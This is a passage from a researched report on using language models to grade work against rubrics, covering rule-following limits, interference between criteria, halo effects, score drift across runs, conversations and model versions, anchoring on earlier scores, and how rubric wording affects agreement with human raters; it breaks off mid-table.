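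*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) gave models up to 160 rules for a short essay. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of its essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. If its success rate per rule had stayed the same as with 10 rules, it would have followed all 40 rules in about 77% of essays. The rate must have fallen, even though the added rules were easy and only required or banned a word. The other four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, were also at or near zero by 80 rules.

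The format of the list mattered much less. Compliance per rule differed by at most about five percentage points between plain text and Markdown, a simple notation for headings and bullet points. Gemini was an exception with other formats, doing 10.7 points worse when 80 rules were in prose and 15 points worse when they were in a table, often because it returned fragments of its own checking instead of an essay. Moving the rules from the system prompt (the standing instructions) to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference for Sonnet.

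These studies differ on how many rules a model can handle. Sonnet 5 usually followed ten of Eliav's rules, while GPT-5.5 followed all of Vasileva's rules less than half the time once there were seven. But Vasileva's rules included avoiding a particular letter throughout and making each sentence longer than the last.

Kutomanov tried to remove such differences by making every rule equally simple. Each rule was to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so no rule affected any other. GPT-4o mini could make 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules, or up to 18 or 19 if every word needed replacing. This result is for one small model from 2024, and 95% is a loose standard, because a grader that was right 95% of the time on each of 37 criteria would get them all right only 15% of the time.

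### What carries over to grading?

The thresholds from these tests don't apply to grading. Rules for writing compete because they all constrain the same text. Harada and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines of code under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when it had five others to follow as well. Kutomanov points out that such data can't show how much of the drop comes from the model's limits and how much from the combined task being harder. A grader's criteria don't compete in this way, because the pupil's answer is already written, and whether it mentions tilt doesn't affect whether it rules out distance. Accuracy may therefore fall less in grading as criteria are added. But deciding whether an explanation is clear takes more judgment than including a word.

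The length of the request is unlikely to be the problem when a model grades a school essay, because the essay and a 40-criterion rubric take up only a few thousand tokens. In a separate experiment, Eliav asked models to recall facts from texts of about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, and they were almost perfect up to 64,000. Length could matter when models grade very long records. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku recalled 38% of facts from plain text, compared with 82% to 87% in the other formats. Applying a criterion is also harder than recalling a fact, so grading may get worse at shorter lengths than recall does.

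Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tested a task closer to grading, in which models had to process many items in one request, such as judging the sentiment of a set of film reviews. Performance fell slightly with 20 to 100 items and collapsed with larger numbers. The task is more like grading many pupils on one criterion than grading one pupil on many criteria.

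Harada and colleagues also used GPT-4o to grade their texts. With five rules, it judged that 81.5% of the texts followed all of them, but only 57.4% did. With ten rules, it passed 65.7% of the texts, but only 21.3% followed every rule, so it must have passed more than half of the texts that broke at least one. Many of these rules require counting words or letters, which language models do poorly, so a rubric about content might give better results.

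### Rubric interference

The most direct evidence from grading is in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Tencent. They tested for interference in four ways, shown here with the seasons rubric.

| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | One criterion becomes the full set | Judge distance alone, then with the other three criteria |
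| Subsetting | A small set becomes a larger one | Judge tilt and distance, then add sunlight and clarity |
| Reordering | The order of the criteria | Move clarity from last to first |
| Noise | Unrelated criteria join the list | Add a criterion about treating a fever |

The pupil's answer stays the same, so the verdict on distance should stay the same too.

In the expansion test on HealthBench's medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of the criteria whether it graded them separately or jointly. But all the verdicts matched in only 36% of the conversations. Random variation can't explain this, because every model agreed with itself at least 98% of the time when given the same request again. The 36% figure is imprecise because the test set had only 50 conversations.

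Further tests with random sets of criteria show how the small changes add up.

| Medical criteria in the request | Verdicts that match | Sets that match entirely | Predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 79.6% | 80% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 60.0% | 61% |
| 8 | 88.4% | 35.0% | 37% |

For Qwen3-32B, one extra criterion was enough to cause nearly all the interference. Adding more hardly changed the rate per criterion, but it meant that more verdicts could change. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, however, the average difference between separate and joint scores grew from 0.20 with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

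A total score can hide changes in the scores for individual criteria. In one example, Qwen3-14B graded an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics on three criteria. Joint grading raised the comprehension score from 3 to 4 and lowered the factuality score from 3 to 2, so the total stayed at 10.

Interference also doesn't necessarily make the verdicts less accurate. On the medical criteria, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1's verdicts 83.0% of the time when it judged the criteria separately and 81.5% when it judged them jointly. The smaller Qwen3-8B agreed more often when judging jointly (77.3%) than separately (72.9%). GPT-4.1 makes mistakes too, so this is only a rough check, but it gives little reason to assume the separate verdict is right whenever the two differ.

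When the researchers shuffled the same medical criteria, Qwen3-32B kept only 90.0% of its verdicts. Changing the order had about as much effect as switching from separate to joint grading, and it is harder to excuse because the order of the criteria shouldn't affect whether an answer meets them.

### Training a grader to keep criteria apart

The researchers' remedy, called Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment, trains a model to judge each criterion in a long list as it would judge that criterion alone. It is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself instead of from a stronger model or human labels. Each training step works like this:

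1. The model in training, called the student, grades a conversation on all the criteria at once. Their order is random, and the list sometimes includes unrelated ones.
2. A program splits the student's output into the analysis of each criterion and the remaining text, such as verdicts and formatting.
3. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, receives the conversation and only one criterion. It doesn't write an analysis but calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token in the student's analysis of that criterion.
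4. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's.

The quantity that training reduces in step 4 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t\in A_i}D\left(p_t,\hat q_t^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of tokens in the analysis of criterion $i$, and $A$ is the set of tokens in all $n$ analyses. The student sees all the criteria and assigns probabilities $p_t$ for the token at position $t$, while the teacher sees only criterion $i$ and assigns $\hat q_t^{(i)}$. $D$ measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are the same.

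A second term keeps the verdicts and formatting close to what the teacher would write given all the criteria. Without it, the student lost the ability to produce structured output within tens of steps. The method therefore changes verdicts indirectly, by changing the analysis that leads to them.

The table compares separate and joint grading before and after training.

| Grader | Medical verdicts that match | Medical conversations that match entirely | Scientific scores that match | Scientific questions that match entirely |
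|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% → 83.0% | 8% → 18% | 71.1% → 85.3% | 12% → 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% → 87.4% | 22% → 34% | 77.4% → 91.4% | 22% → 59% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% → 90.3% | 34% → 38% | 76.8% → 90.0% | 23% → 52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% → 88.1% | 36% → 36% | 72.0% → 88.0% | 25% → 42% |

Training helped every model on the scientific questions, but it did not help the largest, Qwen3-32B, on the medical conversations. The researchers suggest that Qwen3-32B was already fairly consistent there and that yes-or-no verdicts provide a coarser training signal than scores. Its high starting point can't be the whole reason, since Qwen3-14B started only slightly lower and did improve. But with 50 test conversations, the difference between 36% and 38% is a single conversation. Qwen3-32B did improve a little on the other medical tests. With eight criteria, for example, the share of sets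 that matched entirely rose from 35.0% to 41.5%.

More consistent verdicts weren't always closer to GPT-4.1's. In joint grading on the medical criteria, training raised Llama's agreement with GPT-4.1 from 72.6% to 75.5% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 77.3% to 73.1%. Using the model's separate verdicts as the standard carries this risk because the student learns their mistakes too.

The method also has practical limits. It requires access to the model's weights, so a school that rents a commercial model can't use it. It reduces the savings from joint grading, because trained models write longer analyses. Qwen3-32B's output on the medical conversations grew from 466 tokens to 762. When Qwen3-14B reasoned before answering, the share of scientific questions that matched entirely rose only from 22% to 29%, partly because the program had trouble identifying which part of the reasoning belonged to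 which criterion.

### Halo

The halo effect, in which a grader's general impression influences the scores on separate criteria, is harder to measure than interference, because those scores are usually correlated even when the grading is perfect. For example, pupils who organise their essays well also tend to write better sentences.

*Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared how strongly scores on different criteria correlated with each other, for teachers and for language models. Five models graded 20 German school essays on ten criteria in one request and returned only the numbers. GPT-3.5's scores on different criteria nearly always correlated at 0.8 or higher. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had higher correlations than the teachers, while those of o1, which reasons before answering, were closer to the teachers'.

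Seßler and colleagues attribute the high correlations to the fact that each token a language model writes depends on the text so far, so a high score for the introduction can raise the score for the plot that follows. If so, the cause is partly interference, and scoring each criterion in a separate request would remove that part. But the comparison with teachers isn't quite fair, because each model score averaged ten runs while each teacher score averaged only about five ratings. Averaging over more ratings removes more random variation, which makes correlations look stronger.

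Low correlations between criteria aren't necessarily a good sign either, because random scores would produce them too. Seßler and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 and Mixtral may have judged each criterion more independently, because their scores on different criteria were only weakly related. But both models' scores were also almost unrelated from one run to the next, with an ICC of −0.04 for Llama and 0.01 for Mixtral.

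A grader can even appear to score a criterion well without judging it. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of writing by language learners, GPT-4.1's complexity scores correlated at 0.848 with human complexity scores. When GPT-4.1 was asked only for an overall score, that score correlated at 0.927 with the same human complexity scores. Agreement on each criterion can therefore show no more than that the grader can rank learners by overall ability.

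A better measure is the correlation that remains after accounting for the overall quality of the work. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring in which separate requests roughly halved the halo, reports an average of 0.26 by this measure, compared with raw correlations of 0.48 to 0.79. The measure still depends on the statistical model used. Values for the same human raters ranged from 0 to 0.26 in an analysis of humans alone and from 0.36 to 0.59 in one that included the language models.

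### What do separate requests cost and gain?

Grading each criterion in a separate request means sending the pupil's work every time, but the grader writes about the same amount either way. Suppose an essay is 1,000 tokens long, each of ten criteria takes 50 tokens to state, and each verdict takes 100 to explain. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, one request covering all ten criteria costs the same as 6,500 input tokens. Ten separate requests cost the same as 15,500, or about 2.4 times as much. For a 10,000-token report, separate requests would cost almost seven times as much as a single one.

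The real increase can be smaller. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, separate requests cost 1.82 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna and 1.56 times as much with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In their earlier work on Autorubric, they paid $130.06 for 5,586 separate judgments of long research reports, or about 2.3 cents each. That is little for a single essay but adds up in training, where a grader may score millions of answers.

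The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Pan and colleagues found that judging criteria separately was more reliable with models from 2025 and earlier. Rao and Callison-Burch tested newer models and found a significant difference in accuracy between separate and joint grading in only 2 of 27 comparisons. Newer models may be better at keeping criteria apart, or the results may differ because the two studies used different criteria. Neither study shows what happens with very long rubrics. The interference study doesn't either, because it capped the list at ten criteria, although some of its medical conversations had as many as 32.

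Separate requests can also leave out useful information. A grader that receives the sunlight criterion without the clarity criterion might withhold the sunlight point because the pupil's sentence is clumsy. With the whole rubric, it could count the clumsiness under clarity instead.

The clearest advantage of separate requests is that changing one criterion can't affect the verdicts on the others. If a teacher rewrites the clarity criterion and grades the class again with joint requests, some pupils may gain or lose the point for distance. Joint requests also complicate experiments on rubric edits, because a change in the total score may come from criteria that nobody edited.

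## Do scores drift when the same rubric is used again and again?

A teacher with 30 pupils uses the seasons rubric 30 times in an evening, and perhaps again the next year. Research on human raters has long documented drift, where raters become harsher or more lenient over time. Whether a model's scores drift depends on what each request contains and which model answers it. People often confuse four situations.

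| Situation | What the model receives with the thirtieth pupil's answer | What can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh request for each pupil | The instructions and the rubric | Random variation |
| One prompt or conversation for the class | The other pupils' answers too, often with their scores | The other answers and scores |
| Earlier score left in the request | A previous score for this pupil's work | The previous score |
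| New model behind the same name | The instructions and the rubric | The new model's severity and other habits |

### Fresh requests

Grading doesn't change a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), which were set in training. The model also has no record of other pupils' work unless the program adds earlier text to the request. Without that text, the thirtieth answer has the same chance of each score as it would have had if it came first.

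Scores are still partly random when the same rubric is reused. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to decide whether answers to questions about medical images were correct, given the official answer. Running the same rubric again on 200 free-text answers changed 5.5% of the verdicts (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 9.6%). A shorter version of the rubric changed 4.0% and a longer version 6.0%. Rewording therefore had no visible effect beyond that of rerunning the same rubric, though 200 answers are too few to rule out a small one.

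Much of the randomness comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. A temperature of zero reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four graders ten times each at temperature zero, mostly on benchmarks where the grader picks the better of two answers. On one of these, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Ayyagari suspects this happens because providers process many customers' requests together, which can alter the rounding in the model's arithmetic, but did not test this.

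Most verdicts stay the same in every run, and the changes are concentrated in a few comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs. On the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once, the rate was about 40%, which implies that only about one comparison in eight was affected. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports the same pattern for two older, smaller models at a temperature of 1.0. Their average rate of changed verdicts was about 14%, but the median across the 29 tasks was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other.

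The few verdicts that change between runs are the borderline ones. Rao and Callison-Burch ran Jev, which returns probabilities, five times on the chemistry students' answers. About 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, and in every case Jev's average probability of "met" was between 40% and 60%. In the seasons example, the pupil's point for tilt probably won't change between runs, but a clarity score on the border between 1 and 2 may.

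Average scores over many pieces of work hardly change between runs. Jev's accuracy on the chemistry answers had a standard deviation of only 0.36 percentage points across the five runs. The leading group of models on each of Ayyagari's benchmarks also stayed the same across Gemini's reruns. But the less consistent Sonnet graders changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs.

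### Many pieces in one prompt or conversation

Grading a whole class in one prompt saves money because the program sends the rubric only once. Many providers also offer a "batch" service. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) explains that this service changes how the provider queues and bills requests but keeps each piece of work in a separate request. One pupil's answer therefore can't affect another's score.

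Putting many short texts in one prompt often barely lowers average accuracy. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models label 3,962 tweets, with 1 to 1,000 tweets per prompt. For six of the models, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt was within two percentage points of accuracy with one. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano lost 27 to 36 points at the largest batch sizes, partly because the program could no longer read their output.

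Models may handle fewer items per prompt when the task is harder. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026), three Qwen3 models kept most of their accuracy with up to about 16 news items per prompt, but only up to about eight mathematics problems. With larger batches, accuracy eventually fell sharply.

Average accuracy can also stay stable while particular pieces of work are scored unfairly. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) compared the scores models gave to search results when the results shared one prompt and when each had a separate request. GPT-4o's scores were similar either way. Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro gave much lower scores in the shared prompt, except to the results at the very start. If a grader did this while marking a class's work in alphabetical order, the same few pupils would benefit every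 time.

Scores can also depend on the quality of the work graded earlier. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Llama 2 model gave documents lower relevance scores when highly relevant documents came before them. A similar effect in classroom grading would lower an average pupil's score when several excellent pupils were graded first. The models are now very old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

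*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested twelve models in long conversations. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts that were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. Each combination ran ten times. In 15.3% of cases, the most common verdict after earlier verdicts differed from the most common one in a new conversation. Some of these differences must be random, although the majority verdict from ten runs varies much less than a single verdict.

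The rate was 29% for code and 6% for meals. The question about code was whether it was "production-ready", and people disagreed much more about which code was borderline than about which meals were. Verdicts also changed more on items the model had judged inconsistently in new conversations, so verdicts on borderline items are again the most likely to change.

Five earlier verdicts shifted the answers about as much as 50 did, so the effect did not build up as fatigue would. In a test with two small models, the position of five one-sided verdicts among 45 balanced ones made no difference. The shift was much smaller when Temkit filled the conversation with 50 trivia questions instead of verdicts, so the earlier verdicts seem to matter more than the length of the conversation.

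The direction of the shift is uncertain. Temkit concludes that earlier verdicts push models towards "no", even when those verdicts are evenly split. But under the paper's own formula, the negative figure for a mostly-"no" conversation means that "no" became less likely. A follow-up that measured token probabilities on the code questions also found a shift towards "yes" in GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" conversations.

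Temkit sorted 21 items from clearly good to clearly bad, and three models judged them in that order in a single conversation. The share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% at the start to 100% by the fourteenth position. A perfect grader's verdicts would show a similar rise, so this result isn't good evidence of drift.

There is little direct evidence about rubric grading. None of these experiments graded essays on several criteria in one conversation and compared the scores with those from fresh requests. Essays are longer than tweets, and their criteria are often vaguer than whether a meal is healthy, so the effects could well be larger for essays. Grading each pupil's essay in a fresh request avoids the problem.

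### Earlier scores in the request

A grading request may include an earlier score when a pupil hands in a revised answer, or when a second grader checks the first one's work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the earlier score affects the new one. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number the person or model has just seen.

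Eight models scored 20 short texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts stayed the same in three conditions:

| Condition | Extra information in the request |
|---|---|
| No metadata | None |
| Revision framing | The answer is a revision |
| Anchored metadata | The answer is a revision, with its attempt number and a prior score |

The prior score, presented in the request as genuine, was a random number below 4. It contained no information about the text, so it should not have affected the new score.

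The table compares anchored metadata with no metadata. Cohen's d is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so the same change gives a larger d when a model's scores vary less.

| Grader | Change in average score | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
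| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

The drop was distinguishable from zero for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, but only narrowly for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. On average, the drop was smaller for code reviews than for summaries, creative writing or factual answers.

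Anchoring may not be the whole explanation. If the prior score anchored the new one, a prior score of 1.0 should lower it more than a prior score of 3.9. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 with no metadata to 4.80 with revision framing and 4.36 with anchored metadata. But with anchored metadata, its probability of writing a 4 instead of a 5 was nearly the same for every prior score. On a summary, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score, which looks like anchoring.

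Another possibility is that graders took the metadata as a sign that the work had already failed, since every prior score was below the pass mark. The anchored condition also added an attempt number, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the score. It also can't show whether a high prior score would make a grader more generous.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar problem with labels. They used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories and an older classifier had also labelled. Where the classifier was wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time with no metadata but only 11.3% of the time when the request included the classifier's label. On messages the classifier had labelled correctly, adding a wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. A second grader is therefore a poor check on the first if it receives the first one's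 verdict.

Telling the model to disregard the metadata prevented the average loss of accuracy on those correctly labelled messages, but it did not reduce the drop in GPT-4.1's score for the summary. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased that drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Leaving out the earlier score is more reliable than asking the model to ignore it.

### A changed model behind the same name

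A school that pays to use a provider's model usually selects it by name. Some names, such as those ending in "latest", refer to whichever version the provider currently offers, so the provider can replace the model without any change to the school's software.

*QuantiBias* (2026), a benchmark of bias in language models, reports that a Gemini grader's scores shifted when it graded the same 150 answers again a day later. The grader had first placed 75 answers in a category called "endorse". On the second run, it moved 24 of those out and no others in, whereas random variation would normally move answers in both directions. The researchers had changed nothing themselves, so the cause may have been a change at Google that they could not see.

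*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) collected new baseline verdicts alongside its later tests, because any difference from the old verdicts could have reflected a model update as well as the experiment.

### How much do versions differ?

*LLM Judges as Raters*, by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, gives the most detailed measurements of how model versions differ in severity. Sunkavalli preregistered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting the data. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English school essays. Each model scored every essay at least three times, in a new request each time.

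On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a range of 219 points. But all 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school that chose a grader by correlation would not have seen this difference.

The human scores come from essay-correction websites that don't identify their raters, so it isn't certain that the graders were too severe. But the 219-point range doesn't depend on those scores, because every model graded the same essays. On the English essays, the average scores of the most and least severe graders differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained raters differed by about 1%. The gap is partly due to comparing the extremes of 11 graders with a single pair of people. Standard deviation allows for this, and by that measure severity still varied 8 to 15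 times as much among the graders as between the raters.

Some graders also compressed the scale, scoring weak essays higher than humans did and strong essays lower, but this varied by essay set. On the Brazilian essays, models averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest fifth. Random errors in the human scores would produce some of this pattern, because the essays with the highest scores tend to include some that a rater overrated. Sunkavalli therefore grouped the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the models' scores with the other rater's. Compression was clear on two of the four English sets, absent on one and reversed on the other.

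The audit's results on halo are less clear. In the preregistered comparison, the graders appeared to show at least as much halo as trained raters, but the graders had scored Brazilian essays and the raters English ones. When both scored the same traits on the same two sets of English essays, the graders' median halo correlations were 0.19 and 0.37, below those of every rater. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the estimates depend heavily on the statistical model.

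Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models. All five differed in severity by more than chance would explain.

| Change of model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 | QWK with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
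| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

The audit measured how far scores could move if a provider secretly replaced one of these models with another, or if a school upgraded without checking. It did not catch a provider doing this, because the models have different names. The change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would make a year group appear 133 points worse than an equally able group the year before.

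Newer versions weren't consistently harsher, more lenient or more accurate. Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would change while agreement with the human scores stayed the same, which would make the change hard to notice. In four of the five cases, agreement changed too. In the fifth, Llama's scores fell by 71 points while its agreement with the human scores, measured by QWK, stayed at 0.38.

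### Averaging, anchor essays and monitoring

Averaging several scores from the same model makes the result more repeatable. Sunkavalli measured this with dependability:

$$\phi(k)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}+\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}/k}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}$ is the variance between essays, $\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}$ is the variance between repeated scores for the same essay, and $k$ is the number of scores in the average. A dependability of 1 means that repeating the process would give the same scores. For the Brazilian essays, the overall variance was 13,716 between essays and 1,877 between repeated scores, so dependability is 0.88 for one score and 0.96 for the average of three. Nine models reached 0.80 with a single score, and the other three needed an average of two scores.

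Averaging three scores reduces the standard deviation between repeats from about 43 points (a variance of 1,877) to 25. But averaging doesn't reduce severity, which the formula leaves out. Sonnet 4.6 would still average 189 points below the human scores after a thousand runs. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best grader's typical error after averaging three scores was larger than the typical difference between two trained raters.

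A program can estimate and correct for a model's severity using anchor essays, which both humans and the model have scored. Sunkavalli tested this after the preregistered analysis, on essays outside the anchor set. Without correction, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 191 points. Subtracting the average gap between human and model scores reduced it to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. With 100 anchors, correcting the spread as well as the average reduced it to 154.

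Ten anchor essays therefore brought most of the available improvement, but a large error remained. Correcting the average can't help when the model ranks two essays in a different order than the human scores do. Some of the remaining error may also come from the human scores.

Each model version needs its own correction. On average, correcting each version with 100 anchor essays almost eliminated the false 133-point decline from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. The remaining difference was at most 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

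Detecting a change is easier than correcting it. Sunkavalli's monitor compares two versions' scores on the same essays and tests whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. With 20 essays, it detected each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms about 5% of the time. Detecting the 19-point Opus change took about 100 essays.

The differences for individual essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of models. With 20 essays, the average difference therefore has a standard error of between 11 points ($47/\sqrt{20}$) and 23 points ($104/\sqrt{20}$). Errors of that size could account for a shift of 19 points, but not one of 133 points.

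A school could check for drift by saving a model's scores for 20 essays and having the model score the same essays again every month. This needs no new human marking, but it can show only whether the scores have changed, not which scores are right. The school would need human scores to correct them.

### When people change the criteria

People's grading criteria can also change while the model stays the same. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues introduced the term "criteria drift" for a problem they saw when people evaluated language models' outputs. People need criteria to grade the outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading.

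Suppose the teacher reads ten answers on the seasons and finds that nobody mentions distance. The teacher might decide that the question didn't ask for it and stop deducting the point. If the written rubric still requires it, a grader that follows the rubric will disagree with the teacher more often, even though the grader hasn't changed. If the teacher updates the rubric halfway through grading the class, pupils will face different standards unless the grader scores the earlier answers again.

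Falling agreement between a grader and a teacher is not enough to show that the grader has drifted, because the teacher's marking may have changed. To check, the teacher can have the grader rescore a few early answers with the original rubric, and can also mark the same answers again without looking at the first marks.

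## What does better wording of the rubric and prompt fix?

If graders fill gaps in a rubric with their own standards, closing the gaps should help. The teacher could make three changes to the seasons rubric.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Split a vague criterion into observable parts | Clarity: 0 unclear, 1 partly clear, 2 clear | (a) Says which half of the Earth is warm in June: met / not met. (b) Links a cause to its effect with a word such as "so" or "because": met / not met |
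| State a boundary case | Rules out distance from the Sun as the cause | The same, plus: "An answer that never mentions distance does not meet this, even if everything else is right" |
| Make a weight explicit | No mention of spelling or punctuation | "Spelling and punctuation are worth 0 points" |

The pupil still gets 4 out of 5, but a grader no longer has to guess what "partly clear" means and has instructions not to deduct a point for the missing apostrophes. The rewrite also changes the standard slightly, since a muddled answer can now earn (b) just by containing the word "because". The teacher has to decide whether that is acceptable.

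Splitting clarity into two yes-or-no parts still allows scores of 0, 1 and 2, but the grader no longer has to decide whether something is "partly" clear, a judgment models often get wrong. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written research reports, all three graders agreed more closely with human-reviewed labels when there were two labels instead of three. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a similar benchmark with more than 2,500 expert-written criteria, reports macro-F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.76 with two labels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Both benchmarks made the two labels by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", so part of the gain comes from discarding partial credit.

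A vague criterion can cause a grader to miss a mistake. In an example from *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a grader that checks whether a customer-service answer is "helpful, factual, and clear" may give a high score to a fluent answer that promises a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics. A criterion that requires the answer to give the return period stated in the policy would direct the grader to the mistake.

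### Edits that raise agreement with raters

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) measured how several rubric edits affect agreement between human and model graders. They kept existing human scores and changed only the rubric given to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. The models scored school essays on three tasks and judged whether chatbot answers followed instructions.

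Agreement in the table is Kendall's tau, averaged over the criteria for each essay task. Tau is the share of all pairs of works that the grader and the raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, with an adjustment for ties.

| Work | Grader | All criteria in one request | Separate requests | Separate requests, added context and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
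| Essays giving an opinion | GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| | Llama | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Essays about a text, general rubric | GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| | Llama | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Essays about a text, task-specific holistic rubric | GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| | Llama | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Following instructions | GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| | Llama | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

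The best edit depends on the model and the task. On the opinion essays, context and examples helped GPT-4o considerably but made Llama slightly worse. On the instruction-following task, asking each question in a separate request helped enormously. Both models leaned heavily towards "yes" when they answered all the questions at once. Examples added little on this task, perhaps because their questions differed from the ones the grader had to answer.

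For the opinion essays, the added context included an instruction to score an unfinished essay on what the pupil had written, a convention that a grader could not have guessed. But Huynh and colleagues added the context and the examples together, so their results can't show which one helped GPT-4o.

They also conclude that complex rubrics reduce agreement, but they did not test this by simplifying one. They infer it from the opinion essays, which had the most complicated holistic rubric. On these essays, GPT-4o agreed better with raters on most of the separate criteria than on the overall score (0.44). Llama showed the opposite pattern, agreeing better on the overall score (0.58) than on any criterion when it judged them all together (at most 0.56).

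Kendall's tau considers only the order of the works, so these gains say nothing about severity.

### Five ways to present a rubric

At the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods:

- **Single rubric:** the grader receives the experts' rubric and the work in one request.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric, adding a persona for the grader, more precise criteria and a decision procedure.
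- **List of items:** the grader checks each required element in a separate request, and a program adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model breaks the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and a program sets their weights.
- **Prompt optimisation:** the software DSPy tries many versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the smallest error on practice data.

Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, none newer than GPT-4.1, graded four kinds of work that experts had already scored. The table shows the average distance between the five models' scores and the expert scores, as a percentage of the scale.

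| Work | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List of items | Decomposition | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 12.9 | 13.5 | – | 15.6 | 25.8 |
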